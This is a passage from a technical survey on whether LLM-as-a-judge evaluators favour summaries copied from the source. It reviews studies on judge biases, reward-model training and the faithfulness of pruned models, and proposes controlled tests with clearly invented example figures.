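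It seems plausible that copied text is more predictable to the judge, since the judge has the source in its prompt when it produces the score. But for this to explain the higher scores, judges would also have to favour predictability itself, rather than something that tends to accompany it, such as simple sentences. This preference would also have to persist in current judges, which are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023. Experiments that reword a summary while keeping its meaning can test all this more directly.

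A judge may also favour its own writing because that writing is familiar. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison with each judge's scores for its own summaries included. The human lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on faithfulness fell from 0.49 to 0.26 points on the five-point scale. To move the average of five judges that far, Claude must have rated its own summaries more than a point higher than the other four judges did. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives about half a point. If a developer uses the original model to judge its own compressed version, the judge may favour the original's summaries, which would hide some or all of any gain the compressed version gets from copying.

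Copied text may also gain when a prompt asks for several scores at once. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single answer. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for the human scores. They attribute this to anchoring, in which each score the model writes influences the next. A copied summary that gets a high mark for faithfulness could therefore get high marks for coherence and relevance too, even if it doesn't deserve them. Asking for each score in a separate prompt avoids the problem but requires more calls to the judge.

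### What happens inside a judge

Whether a judge treats a paraphrase as a kind of error depends partly on how it works internally. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied how errors affect the ratings of Themis and Prometheus, two small models trained specifically to rate text. They had GPT-4o insert eight kinds of error into clean summaries, including swapped names, changed numbers and wrong tenses. They then ran a judge on the damaged summary while replacing some of the judge's internal values with those from its run on the clean version. If this restored the original rating, the replaced values must have carried information about the error.

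Both judges have 32 layers, which process the text one after another. The changed word had an effect within the first few layers. In Themis, that effect then reached the end of the prompt at around layers 13 to 15 through attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. The rating formed only at layer 25 or 26. For swapped names and numbers, the attention effects were concentrated at the changed word, which Vasava and Jiang interpret as the model retrieving the matching detail from the article. Themis settled on a rating of 2 after a swapped name but 4 after a wrong tense.

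This suggests that the two judges check details against the source at least some of the time. Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs in which the error changed the rating, so their results don't show how often a judge misses an error altogether. They also left out changes of style, which involve too many words at once for their method to trace. Their experiments therefore don't show whether replacing "rusted" with "corroded" would set off the same internal response as a wrong name, or none at all.

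### Training a model on the scores

Reinforcement learning can reveal biases in a judge's scoring that a single comparison would not show. It adjusts a model, over many attempts, to produce whatever gets a high score. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to copied text, the model may end up copying a great deal.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) paid people to choose the best of four summaries, and trained a language model, known as a reward model, to predict the choices. They then trained a version of GPT-2 to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. Although nothing in its design was meant to encourage copying, after 60,000 human comparisons GPT-2 was copying whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail.

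The copied summaries deserved much of their reward because they were usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of them from each dataset and found 26 accurate on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/Daily Mail. A version of GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries used more of its own words, but only 8 of its summaries were accurate on TL;DR and 19 on CNN/Daily Mail. It often introduced errors by swapping names or combining sentences.

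Accuracy doesn't fully explain the preference for copying, though. The paid judges also preferred the copying model's summaries to the human reference summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Using the first three sentences of the text as the summary did better still, beating the copying model for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles. The instructions told judges to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some judges looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy, and that the researchers' quality checks failed to catch this. Poor reference summaries may also have contributed.

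The reward model was a language model, so this is a documented case of a language model scoring copied text higher. It learned to do so from people. Developers also train many of today's judges on human preferences, so those judges may favour copied text too, but that is a guess. Such training does not inevitably lead to copying. When Ziegler and colleagues started from the version of GPT-2 that had already learned to imitate human summaries, the trained model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/Daily Mail.

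Human preferences combine many criteria. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) isolated faithfulness in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. Their reward came from an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. A summary earned more the more confident that model was that it followed from the source. A penalty kept the summariser, an 11-billion-parameter version of the T5 model, from drifting too far from its starting point. Roit and colleagues knew that copying might be an easy way to earn the reward, so they measured it. The table shows the results for the version with the weaker penalty:

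| Dataset | Coverage before | Coverage after | Density before | Density after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 69% | 75% | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| TL;DR | 91% | 93% | 3.86 | 4.14 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 95% | 95% | 5.50 | 5.32 |

(The CNN/Daily Mail figures come from the models trained on TL;DR. Roit and colleagues found the matching text with a standard Python routine in place of the *Newsroom* search, so the numbers are comparable with one another but not with those from other papers.)

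Copying rose a little on XSum, hardly changed on TL;DR, and fell slightly on CNN/Daily Mail when measured by density. The share of XSum summaries that the entailment model accepted rose from 64% to 95%. Human readers were stricter, but the share they judged fully supported by the source also rose, from 27% to 57%. They also thought the new summaries chose more important content. So a reward for faithfulness can improve a summariser without making it copy much more. Starting from a model that already wrote abstractive summaries probably helped, as it did for Ziegler and colleagues.

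The summaries became safer mostly by becoming less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 XSum summaries for which the entailment model's label changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the summariser dropped a detail, such as a place or a cause. In 13, it replaced a detail with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". With the weaker penalty, the average length fell from 22 words to 18. The smallest model they trained shortened its summaries much more, to about half the length of the references. An evaluator who checks only for copying could miss a model that has raised its faithfulness score by leaving things out.

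## Testing whether a particular judge favours copying

The possible reasons for scoring copied text higher may not apply equally to every judge, so developers have to test the judge and prompt they plan to use together. They can compare the judge's scores for copied and reworded summaries with the same content, add errors to both kinds, reword the source but not the summary, and score some texts that take no skill to produce.

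The most direct of these tests compares a judge's scores for copied summaries with its scores for equally faithful rewordings. Nobody seems to have published such a test for current judges. In the closest experiments, researchers either edited summaries that a language model had written or compared systems that differ in many ways besides how much they copy.

### Pairs with the same content

The simplest test is to give the judge two summaries that differ only in wording. One consists of a few sentences copied from the source that make a decent summary on their own, and the other rewrites those sentences without adding, dropping or changing any fact. The two summaries of the pool closure are such a pair, with densities of 13.3 and 0.92. At least two people who don't know the purpose of the test should then check that the source supports both versions and that both convey the same facts, and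 say which version they would rather read.

Comparing the judge's choices with those of human readers helps explain its preference. If readers prefer the copied version 60% of the time and the judge prefers it 62% of the time, the judge is probably responding to something that readers notice too, such as clumsy rewriting. If readers split evenly but the judge picks the copied version 70% of the time, its preference probably comes from the wording. If both split evenly, the judge has no preference large enough to worry about, provided that the test had enough pairs to detect one.

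Writing good pairs is the hard part. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports the same problem in a test of whether judges favour their own answers, because it is hard to rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. One useful control is to reword a summary that is already in new words. If this lowers the score as much as rewording a copied summary does, the judge is reacting to side effects of rewriting, such as awkward phrases and small shifts in meaning, rather than to the loss of the source's words.

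If a language model writes the rewordings, each pair also compares human prose with machine prose, because the copied sentences usually come from a human journalist. This difference can strongly affect which version the judge prefers. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine models of roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters choose between human-written and machine-written summaries of about 100 words, and the models rarely chose the human one. Stronger judges may lean the other way, since those in the comparison by Liu and colleagues mostly ranked human summaries higher. Having people write at least some of the rewordings shows whether authorship affects the result.

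(The subtitle of *Blind to the Human Touch* mentions "overlap bias", so it is easy to mistake for a study of copying. Fang and colleagues measured how many words and phrases a machine summary shared with the human summary, not with the source. All but one of their judges leaned more towards the machine summary when it shared less with the human one. Such a summary could have copied its source heavily or hardly at all.)

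### Controlling for length, order and labels

A copied sentence is often longer than a tight rewording of it, and judges tend to favour length. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than the losers on average. Asking for a particular length wasn't enough, because only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the target. So a program counted the words in each draft and sent it back, stating how far it was from the target, until the length fit. This reduced the average gap to about one word and the longer summary's share of wins to 57%.

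Since 57% is still above 50%, a copying test should also make the copied version slightly longer in half the pairs and slightly shorter in the other half, so that any remaining preference for length roughly cancels out.

Every pair also needs to go to the judge in both orders. When Zarei and colleagues forced a choice, swapping the order changed the preferred summary on up to 53% of pairs. The summary next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout they tested. A tester who always put the copied version there could easily mistake that advantage for a preference for copying.

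Suppose a judge sees 400 pairs in both orders, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Copied version wins in both orders | 124 |
| Reworded version wins in both orders | 76 |
| Choice changes with the order | 200 |

The copied version wins 62% of the 200 decided pairs. With no preference, chance would typically move that share by about 3.5 percentage points either side of 50%, so a 12-point gap is good evidence of a preference. The copied version wins only 56% of all 800 verdicts, because each version wins once in the undecided half of the pairs. Both figures are worth reporting. Detecting a weaker preference takes more pairs. Measuring the share to within 5 points needs nearly 400 decided pairs, or about 770 pairs in total if half are undecided.

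Zarei and colleagues found that letting the judge answer "Equal", the right answer for a well-matched pair, made verdicts less consistent between the two orders in six of eight combinations when it was the only change. This was partly because judges called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. The option worked much better when the judge scored each criterion separately and wrote an analysis of the summaries before choosing. Adding both the analysis and the "Equal" option to criterion-by-criterion judging cut inconsistency by 44% to 65%. The same summary then won in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and the judges called most of the others equal both times.

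Allowing ties is useful for a copying test, but a developer whose real evaluation uses forced choices should test those too. A judge that appears unbiased when it can declare a tie may still favour copied text when it has to choose.

File names and labels also need to be hidden from the judge. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small judges on pairs of paraphrases written by the same model. Without labels, Gemma-2-9B split its choices 540 to 460. When one paraphrase was labelled as a language model's work and the other as a traditional system's, it chose the one with the language model label all 1,000 times. A label such as "pruned 50%" could have a similar effect.

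Small judges may also need more pairs than large ones, because their ratings of copied text can be erratic. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 models of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters rate the SummEval summaries. They predicted each rating from the summary's overall quality, the strictness of the rater and the criterion, and counted a case as hard if the ratings differed from the predictions by more than the median amount. For summaries from extractive systems, 51.8% of cases were hard for the models, compared with 38.9% for people. For abstractive systems, the figures were 49.4% and 53.7%. Hardness measures instability, so these results don't show whether the models rated copied text too high or too low.

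### What happened when researchers reworded summaries

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024, revised 2025) provides the best evidence on rewording. It tests one prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, and five specialised metrics for checking a text against a source. QuestEval generates questions about both texts and compares the answers. SummaC-Conv uses an entailment model, while UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are small models trained for the task.

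One study paired summaries that contained an error with versions that a person had corrected. It then used a version of GPT-4 to edit summaries in ways that should preserve the facts, such as paraphrasing, simplifying or swapping in synonyms. A good metric's score should change for the corrections but not for the other edits. GPT-4o-mini came closest to this. It consistently scored the corrected versions higher and was largely unaffected by the other edits, though negations such as "did not realise it was not" caused some problems. Scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore changed too much after harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more for these than for real corrections.

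One of the edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source. The error was still there, but four of the five specialised metrics gave the longer summary a disproportionately high score, and in many cases the gain was at least as large as the gain from fixing the error. QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini were the exceptions. (QuestEval has little to boast about, as it barely responded to the corrections either.)

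Averaging could produce some of this apparent reward for copying. A metric that scores each sentence and takes the mean gives 50% to a summary with one wrong sentence out of two. Adding any true sentence, copied or not, raises the score to 67%. A tester can separate the two effects by adding a reworded version of the same irrelevant sentence instead and comparing its gain with that of the copied version.

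Ramprasad and Wallace also raised the scores of most of the specialised metrics, by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, by appending empty phrases unrelated to the source, such as "the document discusses". GPT-4o-mini's scores again hardly changed. So even where a specialised metric does favour copied text, copying may be one of several surface features that affect its scores.

In another experiment, they tested how well surface features alone could predict faithfulness. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from features such as shared word pairs, shared names, the share of new words and the relative lengths of the texts. They classed a summary as easy if the network was confidently right about it, hard if it was confidently wrong, and medium otherwise. The hard cases should therefore include summaries that resemble the source but contain an error, and summaries that look different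 from the source but are correct.

All six metrics, including GPT-4o-mini, did substantially worse on the hard cases than on the easy ones, though GPT-4o-mini, UniEval and MiniCheck held up better than the others. The drop does not establish that even the prompted judge relied partly on overlap, because the hard cases may simply contain subtler errors. Some of the human labels may also be wrong, and a mislabelled summary is quite likely to end up in the hard group, since the network's guess would disagree with the label.

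Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated most of these edits on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. They tested six specialised metrics but no prompted judge. A larger version of MiniCheck was very stable, except with negations. AlignScore and BARTScore both fell sharply on paraphrased summaries of court judgments. BARTScore measures how probable a summary is given its source, so it should be especially sensitive to changes in wording. It looked steady on the other two datasets, but its average there was only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it could not have fallen much.

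These results are good evidence against assuming that every judge favours copied text. Most of the edits that misled the specialised metrics did not mislead GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even in 2024. But the results don't show that other judges are free of this bias. Most of the edited summaries were already in a model's own words, so rewording them is closer to the control described earlier than to a comparison of copied and reworded text. Ramprasad and Wallace also scored only faithfulness, whereas the familiarity bias found in GPT-4 was largest for coherence.

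### Crossing copying with errors

A judge can treat faithful copies and faithful rewordings alike and still miss errors in copied text. To detect this, a test needs four kinds of summary. The longer report on swimming pools contained these three sentences: "Harwick College reopened its pool in March. The pool at Mill Lane is closed. It needs repairs costing £400,000." They are enough to make one of each:

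| | Copied | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The pool at Mill Lane is closed. It needs repairs costing £400,000. | Mill Lane's swimming baths have shut, and fixing them will cost £400,000. |
| Unfaithful | Harwick College reopened its pool in March. It needs repairs costing £400,000. | Harwick College's baths, back in use since March, require £400,000 of work. |

All four are 12 words long. Both unfaithful versions give the repairs to the wrong pool. A tester would write a set like this for each of a few hundred sources, have the judge score every summary separately for faithfulness, and average the scores in each cell. Here are invented results for three judges on a scale from 1 to 5:

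| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, faithful | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Reworded, faithful | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Copied, unfaithful | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Reworded, unfaithful | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Gain from copying when faithful | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gain from copying when unfaithful | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Points lost for an error in copied text | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Points lost for an error in reworded text | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

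Judge A responds only to errors. Judge B detects errors equally well in both kinds of text, but adds half a point for copying. Judge C scores faithful summaries almost equally, so it would pass a test that used only matched, accurate pairs. But it misses most errors created by combining copied sentences.

These differences can change which model looks better. Suppose the original model rewords everything and makes an error in 5% of its summaries, while its compressed version copies everything and makes an error in 30%. From the cell averages, Judge A would give them 4.48 and 3.85. Judge B would give both exactly 4.20, because the bonus for copying offsets the penalty for the extra errors. Judge C would put the compressed model ahead, 4.48 to 4.39, even though six times as many of its summaries contain an error.

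A test that uses only two of the cells, such as FIB's main comparison of unfaithful copies with faithful human summaries, cannot distinguish these problems.

The errors in the two unfaithful cells need to be equally serious and equally visible. The pool example doesn't fully meet this requirement, because the copied version only implies the false claim, through the word "It", while the reworded version states it outright. A judge could reasonably penalise the outright statement more. It makes sense to add sets in which both versions contain the same wrong figure, say £40,000. The copied version then differs from an exact copy by one word, but the comparison is fairer.

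The judge may also give nearly everything full marks. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), the *G-Eval* method produced average faithfulness scores between 4.96 and 4.99 for every system, while human readers gave GPT-5 4.42 and another system 3.98. Such a judge would show no gain from copying in any cell because its scores hardly vary. The tester can spot this problem in the four cells, since the points lost for an error would also be close to zero. The tester can then switch to pairwise choices or have the judge check each sentence separately.

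Other criteria are worth scoring in separate runs, because a judge can behave differently on each. The judges used by Liu and colleagues consistently preferred human summaries for informativeness and faithfulness, but their preference shifted partly towards the models' summaries for coherence and conciseness. A preference for copying might likewise affect one score but not another.

### Rewording the source

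A tester can reword the source instead of the summary, without changing its facts, and have the judge score the same summary against both versions. The summary's length, grammar, coherence and author stay the same, so only its overlap with the source changes. If the score is lower against the reworded source, the judge is rewarding shared wording or failing to recognise a paraphrase as support. Either would be a problem when comparing a model that copies with one that rewords.

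The reworded source might, however, be less clear than the original, and this could affect the score of any summary. Adding a second summary, copied from the reworded source, allows for this. The judge then scores both summaries against both sources. With invented scores:

| | Scored against the original source | Scored against the reworded source |
|---|---|---|
| Summary copied from the original | 4.5 | 4.2 |
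| Summary copied from the reworded version | 4.0 | 4.3 |

Each summary scores 0.3 points higher against the source it was copied from, so the judge adds about 0.3 points for shared wording. Averaged over the two sources, the summary copied from the original gets 4.35 and the other gets 4.15. The 0.2-point difference presumably reflects how well they are written. A tester who used only the original source would see a gap of 0.5 points and might attribute all of it to copying.

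People need a long time to check a complete reworded article, so short documents are the practical choice. The articles should also be newer than the judge's training data, because a judge trained on an article may have memorised its original wording. For this reason, Zarei and colleagues used *Guardian* science articles from the second half of 2025.

Remembered facts can distort a judge's scores even when wording does not. Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4o-mini score summaries against Wikipedia-based articles with altered facts. In 3.1% of cases, it rated a summary that was true in the real world but unsupported by the altered article above one that the article supported. With unaltered articles, it rated an unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. Rewording a source should therefore leave its names, numbers and claims unchanged.

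### Scoring texts that take no skill

Some copied texts are easy to produce and should get predictable scores from a judge, so an odd score is a quick sign that something is wrong.

| Text | Scores it deserves | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences | High faithfulness and coherence; completeness depends on the kind of document | High completeness even when the main point comes late |
| Random sentences | Mostly high faithfulness; low completeness and coherence | Completeness or coherence close to that of a good summary |
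| The whole source | Full faithfulness and completeness; low conciseness | A high overall score |

The opening sentences of a news story make a good summary because reporters usually put the main facts first, so a high score for them is weak evidence that a judge favours copying. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) describes two common versions of this kind of summary, one that takes the first three sentences and one that takes as many as a typical summary needs. The paper also notes that how much of the important content comes at the start varies a lot between kinds of text. Meeting transcripts or legal judgments may therefore make a better test than news.

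Random sentences from the source are more revealing because they are copied word for word, giving a coverage of 1.00, but not chosen for their content. A judge should still score them well for faithfulness, apart from the occasional misleading "it" or "they". If it also scores them highly for completeness, the copying or the high faithfulness score is probably raising the completeness score, which neither should affect. The random selection should be as long as the real summaries, because a longer one will include more of the important content by chance.

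Scoring the whole source as a summary of itself can reveal a fault in the scoring method as well as in the judge. Under the *FineSurE* definitions, the 62-word story about Mill Lane would get a perfect score. Everything in it is supported, it conveys all five key facts, and each of its four sentences contains at least one of them, so its conciseness is 100%. A longer article would score lower on conciseness, because many of its sentences would contain no key fact.

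There is little point in scoring faithfulness when every system in a comparison extracts sentences. *LexLattice* (2026), a study of extractive summarisation in 24 languages, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 only to judge the systems' choice of content. The same kind of prompt would suit the random sentences, since content is what separates them from a good summary.

Gilhuly and Shahzad ran a test of this sort with TextRank, the algorithm that picks two sentences from each article. GPT-3.5-Turbo checked the summaries from TextRank and six language models in two ways. In one, it wrote yes-or-no questions about a summary and answered them from both the summary and the source. In the other, it broke the summary into facts and checked each against the source. TextRank scored 0.798 on the questions, sixth of the seven systems, and 0.879 on the facts, second to GPT-3.5-Turbo's own summaries. Neither method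 gave TextRank a near-perfect score, although its sentences came straight from the articles.

Much of the shortfall came from the checking itself. As a control, the judge also checked each summary's facts against that same summary, where every answer should have been "true". TextRank scored only 0.888 on this control, so 0.879 was about as high as the copied summaries could realistically score. The language models Mistral, Llama 3 and Falcon did better on the control, at 0.906 to 0.921, but worse against the source, at 0.854 to 0.874. They may have made more errors, or the judge may have had more trouble matching their new wording to the article, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores. Copying gave no obvious advantage on either method. By contrast, when *GenerationPrograms* used the specialised checker MiniCheck, extractive summaries were rated the most faithful.

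Tapwal and colleagues found that their five small judges strongly preferred model-written summaries to copied ones. Each judge chose the better summary overall from pairs containing one by a language model and one by a classical extractive system, with 1,000 pairs for each of four extractive systems. In 18 of the 20 combinations of judge and system, the judge chose the model-written summary every time. In the other two, it did so 995 and 970 times out of 1,000.

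These judges may still have a moderate preference for copied wording, because the large difference in fluency and coherence between classical and language model summaries would hide it. Classical systems choose sentences mainly for their importance, so the result may jump between topics, repeat a point or begin with "He also said" when no one has been mentioned. A language model produces connected prose, and any judge asked for the better summary overall should give credit for that.

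Length may have added to the gap. The prompt asked the model for 500 words, although the source documents were 500 to 1,200 tokens long, and Tapwal and colleagues don't report how long the extractive summaries were. Their paper also reports almost even results under a heading that describes one summary as extractive, but these appear to come from the pairs of paraphrases by a single model, so they are not evidence that copied and reworded summaries tie.

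The contest does show that a preference for copying, if these judges have one, is too weak to make up for poor connections between sentences. A compressed language model is a harder case because it can copy whole sentences and still replace an unclear pronoun, drop a repeated point and put everything in a sensible order. To imitate that, a tester should have someone choose sentences that fit together and repair the joins with as few new words as possible. The tester should then match the lengths of this summary and a reworded one, and ask the judge to compare them.

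## Reading the summarisation scores of compressed models

Copying is one possible reason why a compressed model's summaries can score as well as the original model's, or better. Under this explanation, compression removes some of the knowledge stored in the model's weights. With less knowledge to add, the model relies more on the source document. Its summaries would then share more wording with that document, and any score that rewards support from the source would stay the same or rise.

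A model that stores the fact that Peveril Point is a cliff, for example, may lose marks for adding it to a summary. If compression removes this fact, the model can't add it, so its faithfulness score goes up.

The evidence for the first link is mixed. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of pruning, quantisation and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), found that compressed models kept most of their performance on multiple-choice tests of knowledge but lost much more on reasoning. However, recognising the right answer in a list is easier than recalling it unprompted. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested recall more directly by having quantised models write shell commands without a source document to supply the names of the software packages. In one small model, the share of invented package names rose from 40.6% to 43.0% when its weights were stored in 8 bits, and was far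 higher with 4-bit storage.

Compression could also damage a model's ability to rephrase and combine points more than it damages memory. The model might then copy because copying is easier, and its scores would look the same as if it copied for the other reason.

### Pruned models that invented less

Chrysostomou and colleagues proposed the chain to explain a result that surprised them. Their study, released in 2023 and published in 2024, is the main historical case. They pruned five models (three sizes of Llama-2, Mistral 7B and OPT-IML 30B) with SparseGPT and Wanda, two methods that use a small sample of text to estimate which weights matter least. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. They removed half the weights with each method, once in the 2:4 pattern and once without a fixed pattern.

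The models then summarised documents from five datasets. Three contain CNN/Daily Mail articles, one has extracts from terms of service, and one has abstracts of medical trials. Three automatic metrics estimated the risk of hallucination, meaning content that the source does not support. The pruned model had a significantly lower risk than its original in 284 of 300 comparisons.

The 300 comparisons are not all independent, because three of the datasets come from the same news collection and two of the metrics are versions of SummaC. Chrysostomou and colleagues also left out two models, Falcon 7B and OPT-IML 1.3B, because pruning had damaged their language too badly. The result therefore applies to models whose language remains reasonably intact after pruning.

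To test the copying explanation, the researchers removed between 10% and 50% of the models' weights in steps and used ROUGE to measure how much each summary overlapped with its source. Across these steps, higher overlap went with lower hallucination risk. The correlations ranged from −0.77 to −0.97 for word pairs and longest common subsequences, and from −0.39 to −0.93 for single words.

These correlations are strong, but each is calculated from only five levels of sparsity, and any two quantities that change steadily with sparsity will correlate. Copying also only partly explains the Llama-2 results. The overlap between these models' summaries and the source fell until about 30% sparsity and then rose sharply, while hallucination risk fell throughout. For Llama-2 13B pruned with Wanda, one SummaC risk ratio (1 means no change from the original model) fell from 0.98 at 10% sparsity to 0.90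 at 30% and 0.73 at 50%. Most of the improvement came while overlap was rising, but copying can't explain the earlier improvement, when overlap was falling.

The metrics may also favour copied text. One of them, HaRiM+, includes the average log probability of the summary's words given the source, which tends to be high for copied passages. Ramprasad and Wallace found that another, SummaC-Conv, gave summaries higher scores when an irrelevant sentence from the source was added. Some of the link between overlap and measured faithfulness could therefore come from how the metrics work. None of the three metrics is a prompted judge, so the 284 comparisons are not evidence about how such a judge treats copying.

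### What human readers noticed

People also compared the summaries, which makes the result more convincing. Two readers saw an original and a pruned summary of each of 100 news articles without knowing which was which, and a third settled their disagreements. Chrysostomou and colleagues chose the two models that had gained most and least on the automatic metrics, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, both pruned with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern. The table gives the number of articles for which readers picked each summary:

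| Which summary... | Llama-2 7B, original | Llama-2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has more unsupported content? | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| omits more crucial information? | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| repeats itself more? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| is closer in meaning to the source? | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

The counts in each pair don't add up to 100 because readers sometimes saw no difference. For Llama-2 7B, splits as uneven as the first three would rarely arise by chance, but one as uneven as 28 to 21 would about four times in ten. The first three differences are smaller for Mistral 7B, and all four could be due to chance, though they are in the same direction as for Llama-2 7B.

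The gain in faithfulness was at least partly real, since people noticed that the pruned Llama-2 7B made fewer claims that the article did not support. But the model also left out more and repeated itself more. A developer who asked only about faithfulness would have seen a clear improvement and missed the added omissions and repetition.

Some of the faults look like side effects of staying close to the source. Summaries tended to repeat themselves when the article did. One article about an auction of letters gave the expected price range twice, and so did its summary. In another article, the son of the American football player Deion Sanders said he ate only "hood doughnuts", and Sanders publicly teased him by reminding him of his trust fund and condo. The summary listed the doughnuts, the trust fund and the condo but left out the father's rebuke, which was the point of the story. A judge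 that checks each detail against the article would find little wrong with this summary.

Comparisons with reference summaries would have revealed little of this. Models pruned with SparseGPT scored significantly higher than the originals on ROUGE or BERTScore in 19 of 100 comparisons and significantly lower in 11. With Wanda, the figures were 20 and 26. The other comparisons showed no significant difference.

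### Models with experts removed

The closest modern counterpart is a study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, who prompted GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to act as judges. They took four mixture-of-experts models with 32 to 256 experts and pruned them in steps of 12.5%. Five of their six pruning methods chose which experts to keep based on the experts' activity on 128 biomedical examples, and the sixth chose at random.

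The judges gave absolute and relative verdicts. For an absolute verdict, a judge classified a single summary as faithful or hallucinated. For a relative verdict, it answered the same four questions as the human readers above, with no ties allowed.

Most of the biomedical results at moderate pruning are null. With the better pruning methods, the two Qwen models could lose up to half their experts without a clear change in reliability. Faithfulness did not rise as it had for the older models, and in news it fell. The absolute hallucination rate for GPT-OSS rose from 1.3% to 11.1% with only 37.5% of its experts removed. Qwen3.6 tolerated more pruning, but its rate still rose from 2.7% to 12.2% when it lost 62.5% of its experts.

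The difference from the 2023 results has several possible causes. Removing whole experts is cruder than removing individual weights, and the choice of experts favoured biomedical text over news. The newer models also made fewer errors before compression. Llama-2 7B invented details often enough for readers to notice, so relying more on the source could prevent many errors, but it could prevent only a few when the original model had a rate of 2.7%.

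The 65% rate at which judges preferred the half-pruned Qwen3.6's summaries for closeness in meaning also comes from these news texts. The model's absolute hallucination rate there was 3.1%, slightly above the original's. When Yamaguchi and colleagues added general text to the examples used for choosing experts, the preference rate dropped to 45%. When they instead quantised the half-pruned model to 4 bits, it dropped to 41%. With 50 documents, chance alone typically moves such a rate by about seven points, and 65% is only about twice that far from an even split. The 65% rate is therefore weak evidence of any improvement, and even weaker evidence that the judges rewarded copying.

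### When shorter summaries look more faithful

The largest improvement in the relative verdicts came from summaries getting shorter. On Multi-XScience, which involves combining several scientific papers, the judges found more unsupported content in the half-pruned Qwen3.6's summaries than in the original's in 50.7% of comparisons. With 75% of the model's experts removed, that figure fell to 20.4%. Taken alone, this drop would suggest that heavy pruning had made the model much more faithful.

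The absolute verdicts showed the opposite trend, with the share of summaries classed as hallucinated rising from 11.9% to 17.9%. (A table in the same paper gives 47.6% and 12.1% for the half-pruned model, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the pattern.) Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the cause was length. The unpruned model's summaries averaged 204.9 words, while those of the model with 75% of its experts removed averaged 97.4.

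A shorter summary makes fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to contain an error. Suppose the original model makes ten claims per summary and gets each one wrong 2% of the time. About 18% of its summaries will contain an error. If a compressed model makes five claims per summary and gets each one wrong twice as often, 4% of the time, about 18% of its summaries will still contain an error. On Multi-XScience, the summaries were shorter after compression but contained errors more often, so the error rate per claim probably rose a good deal.

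The forced choice may have exaggerated the effect. More than 80% of the heavily pruned model's summaries passed the absolute test, so many pairs probably contained no unsupported content. The judge still had to name one summary as having more of it, and the longer one was a natural guess.

A model that reworded everything and copied nothing would get the same apparent improvement if its summaries halved in length. The judges also said the pruned model omitted more crucial information in over 63% of comparisons, which revealed the problem. At 75% pruning, Qwen3's summaries also shrank from 368 words to 263, and GPT-OSS's from 383 to 280.

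Pruning can lengthen summaries too. On the news texts, every model except Qwen3.6 became repetitive under heavy pruning, and the repetition added as many as 149 words to the average summary. ROUGE and BERTScore stayed within 2% of their original values with up to 62.5% pruning, even as repetition and hallucination increased.

The judges did better than those metrics at detecting some kinds of damage. After 37.5% of Qwen3.6's experts were removed at random, its ROUGE and BERTScore on summaries of medical trials hardly changed. But the judges rated its summary as omitting more than the original model's in 79% of comparisons, and preferred it for closeness in meaning in only 33%. A prompted judge can therefore detect a serious loss of content if it is asked to check for one.

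### How far the judges agreed with people

Yamaguchi and colleagues had three people assess 30 of the cases. The table gives the agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Experts removed | Cases | Absolute: between people | Absolute: people and judges | Relative: between people | Relative: people and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 8 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
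| 37.5% to 50% | 9 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| 62.5% or more | 13 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

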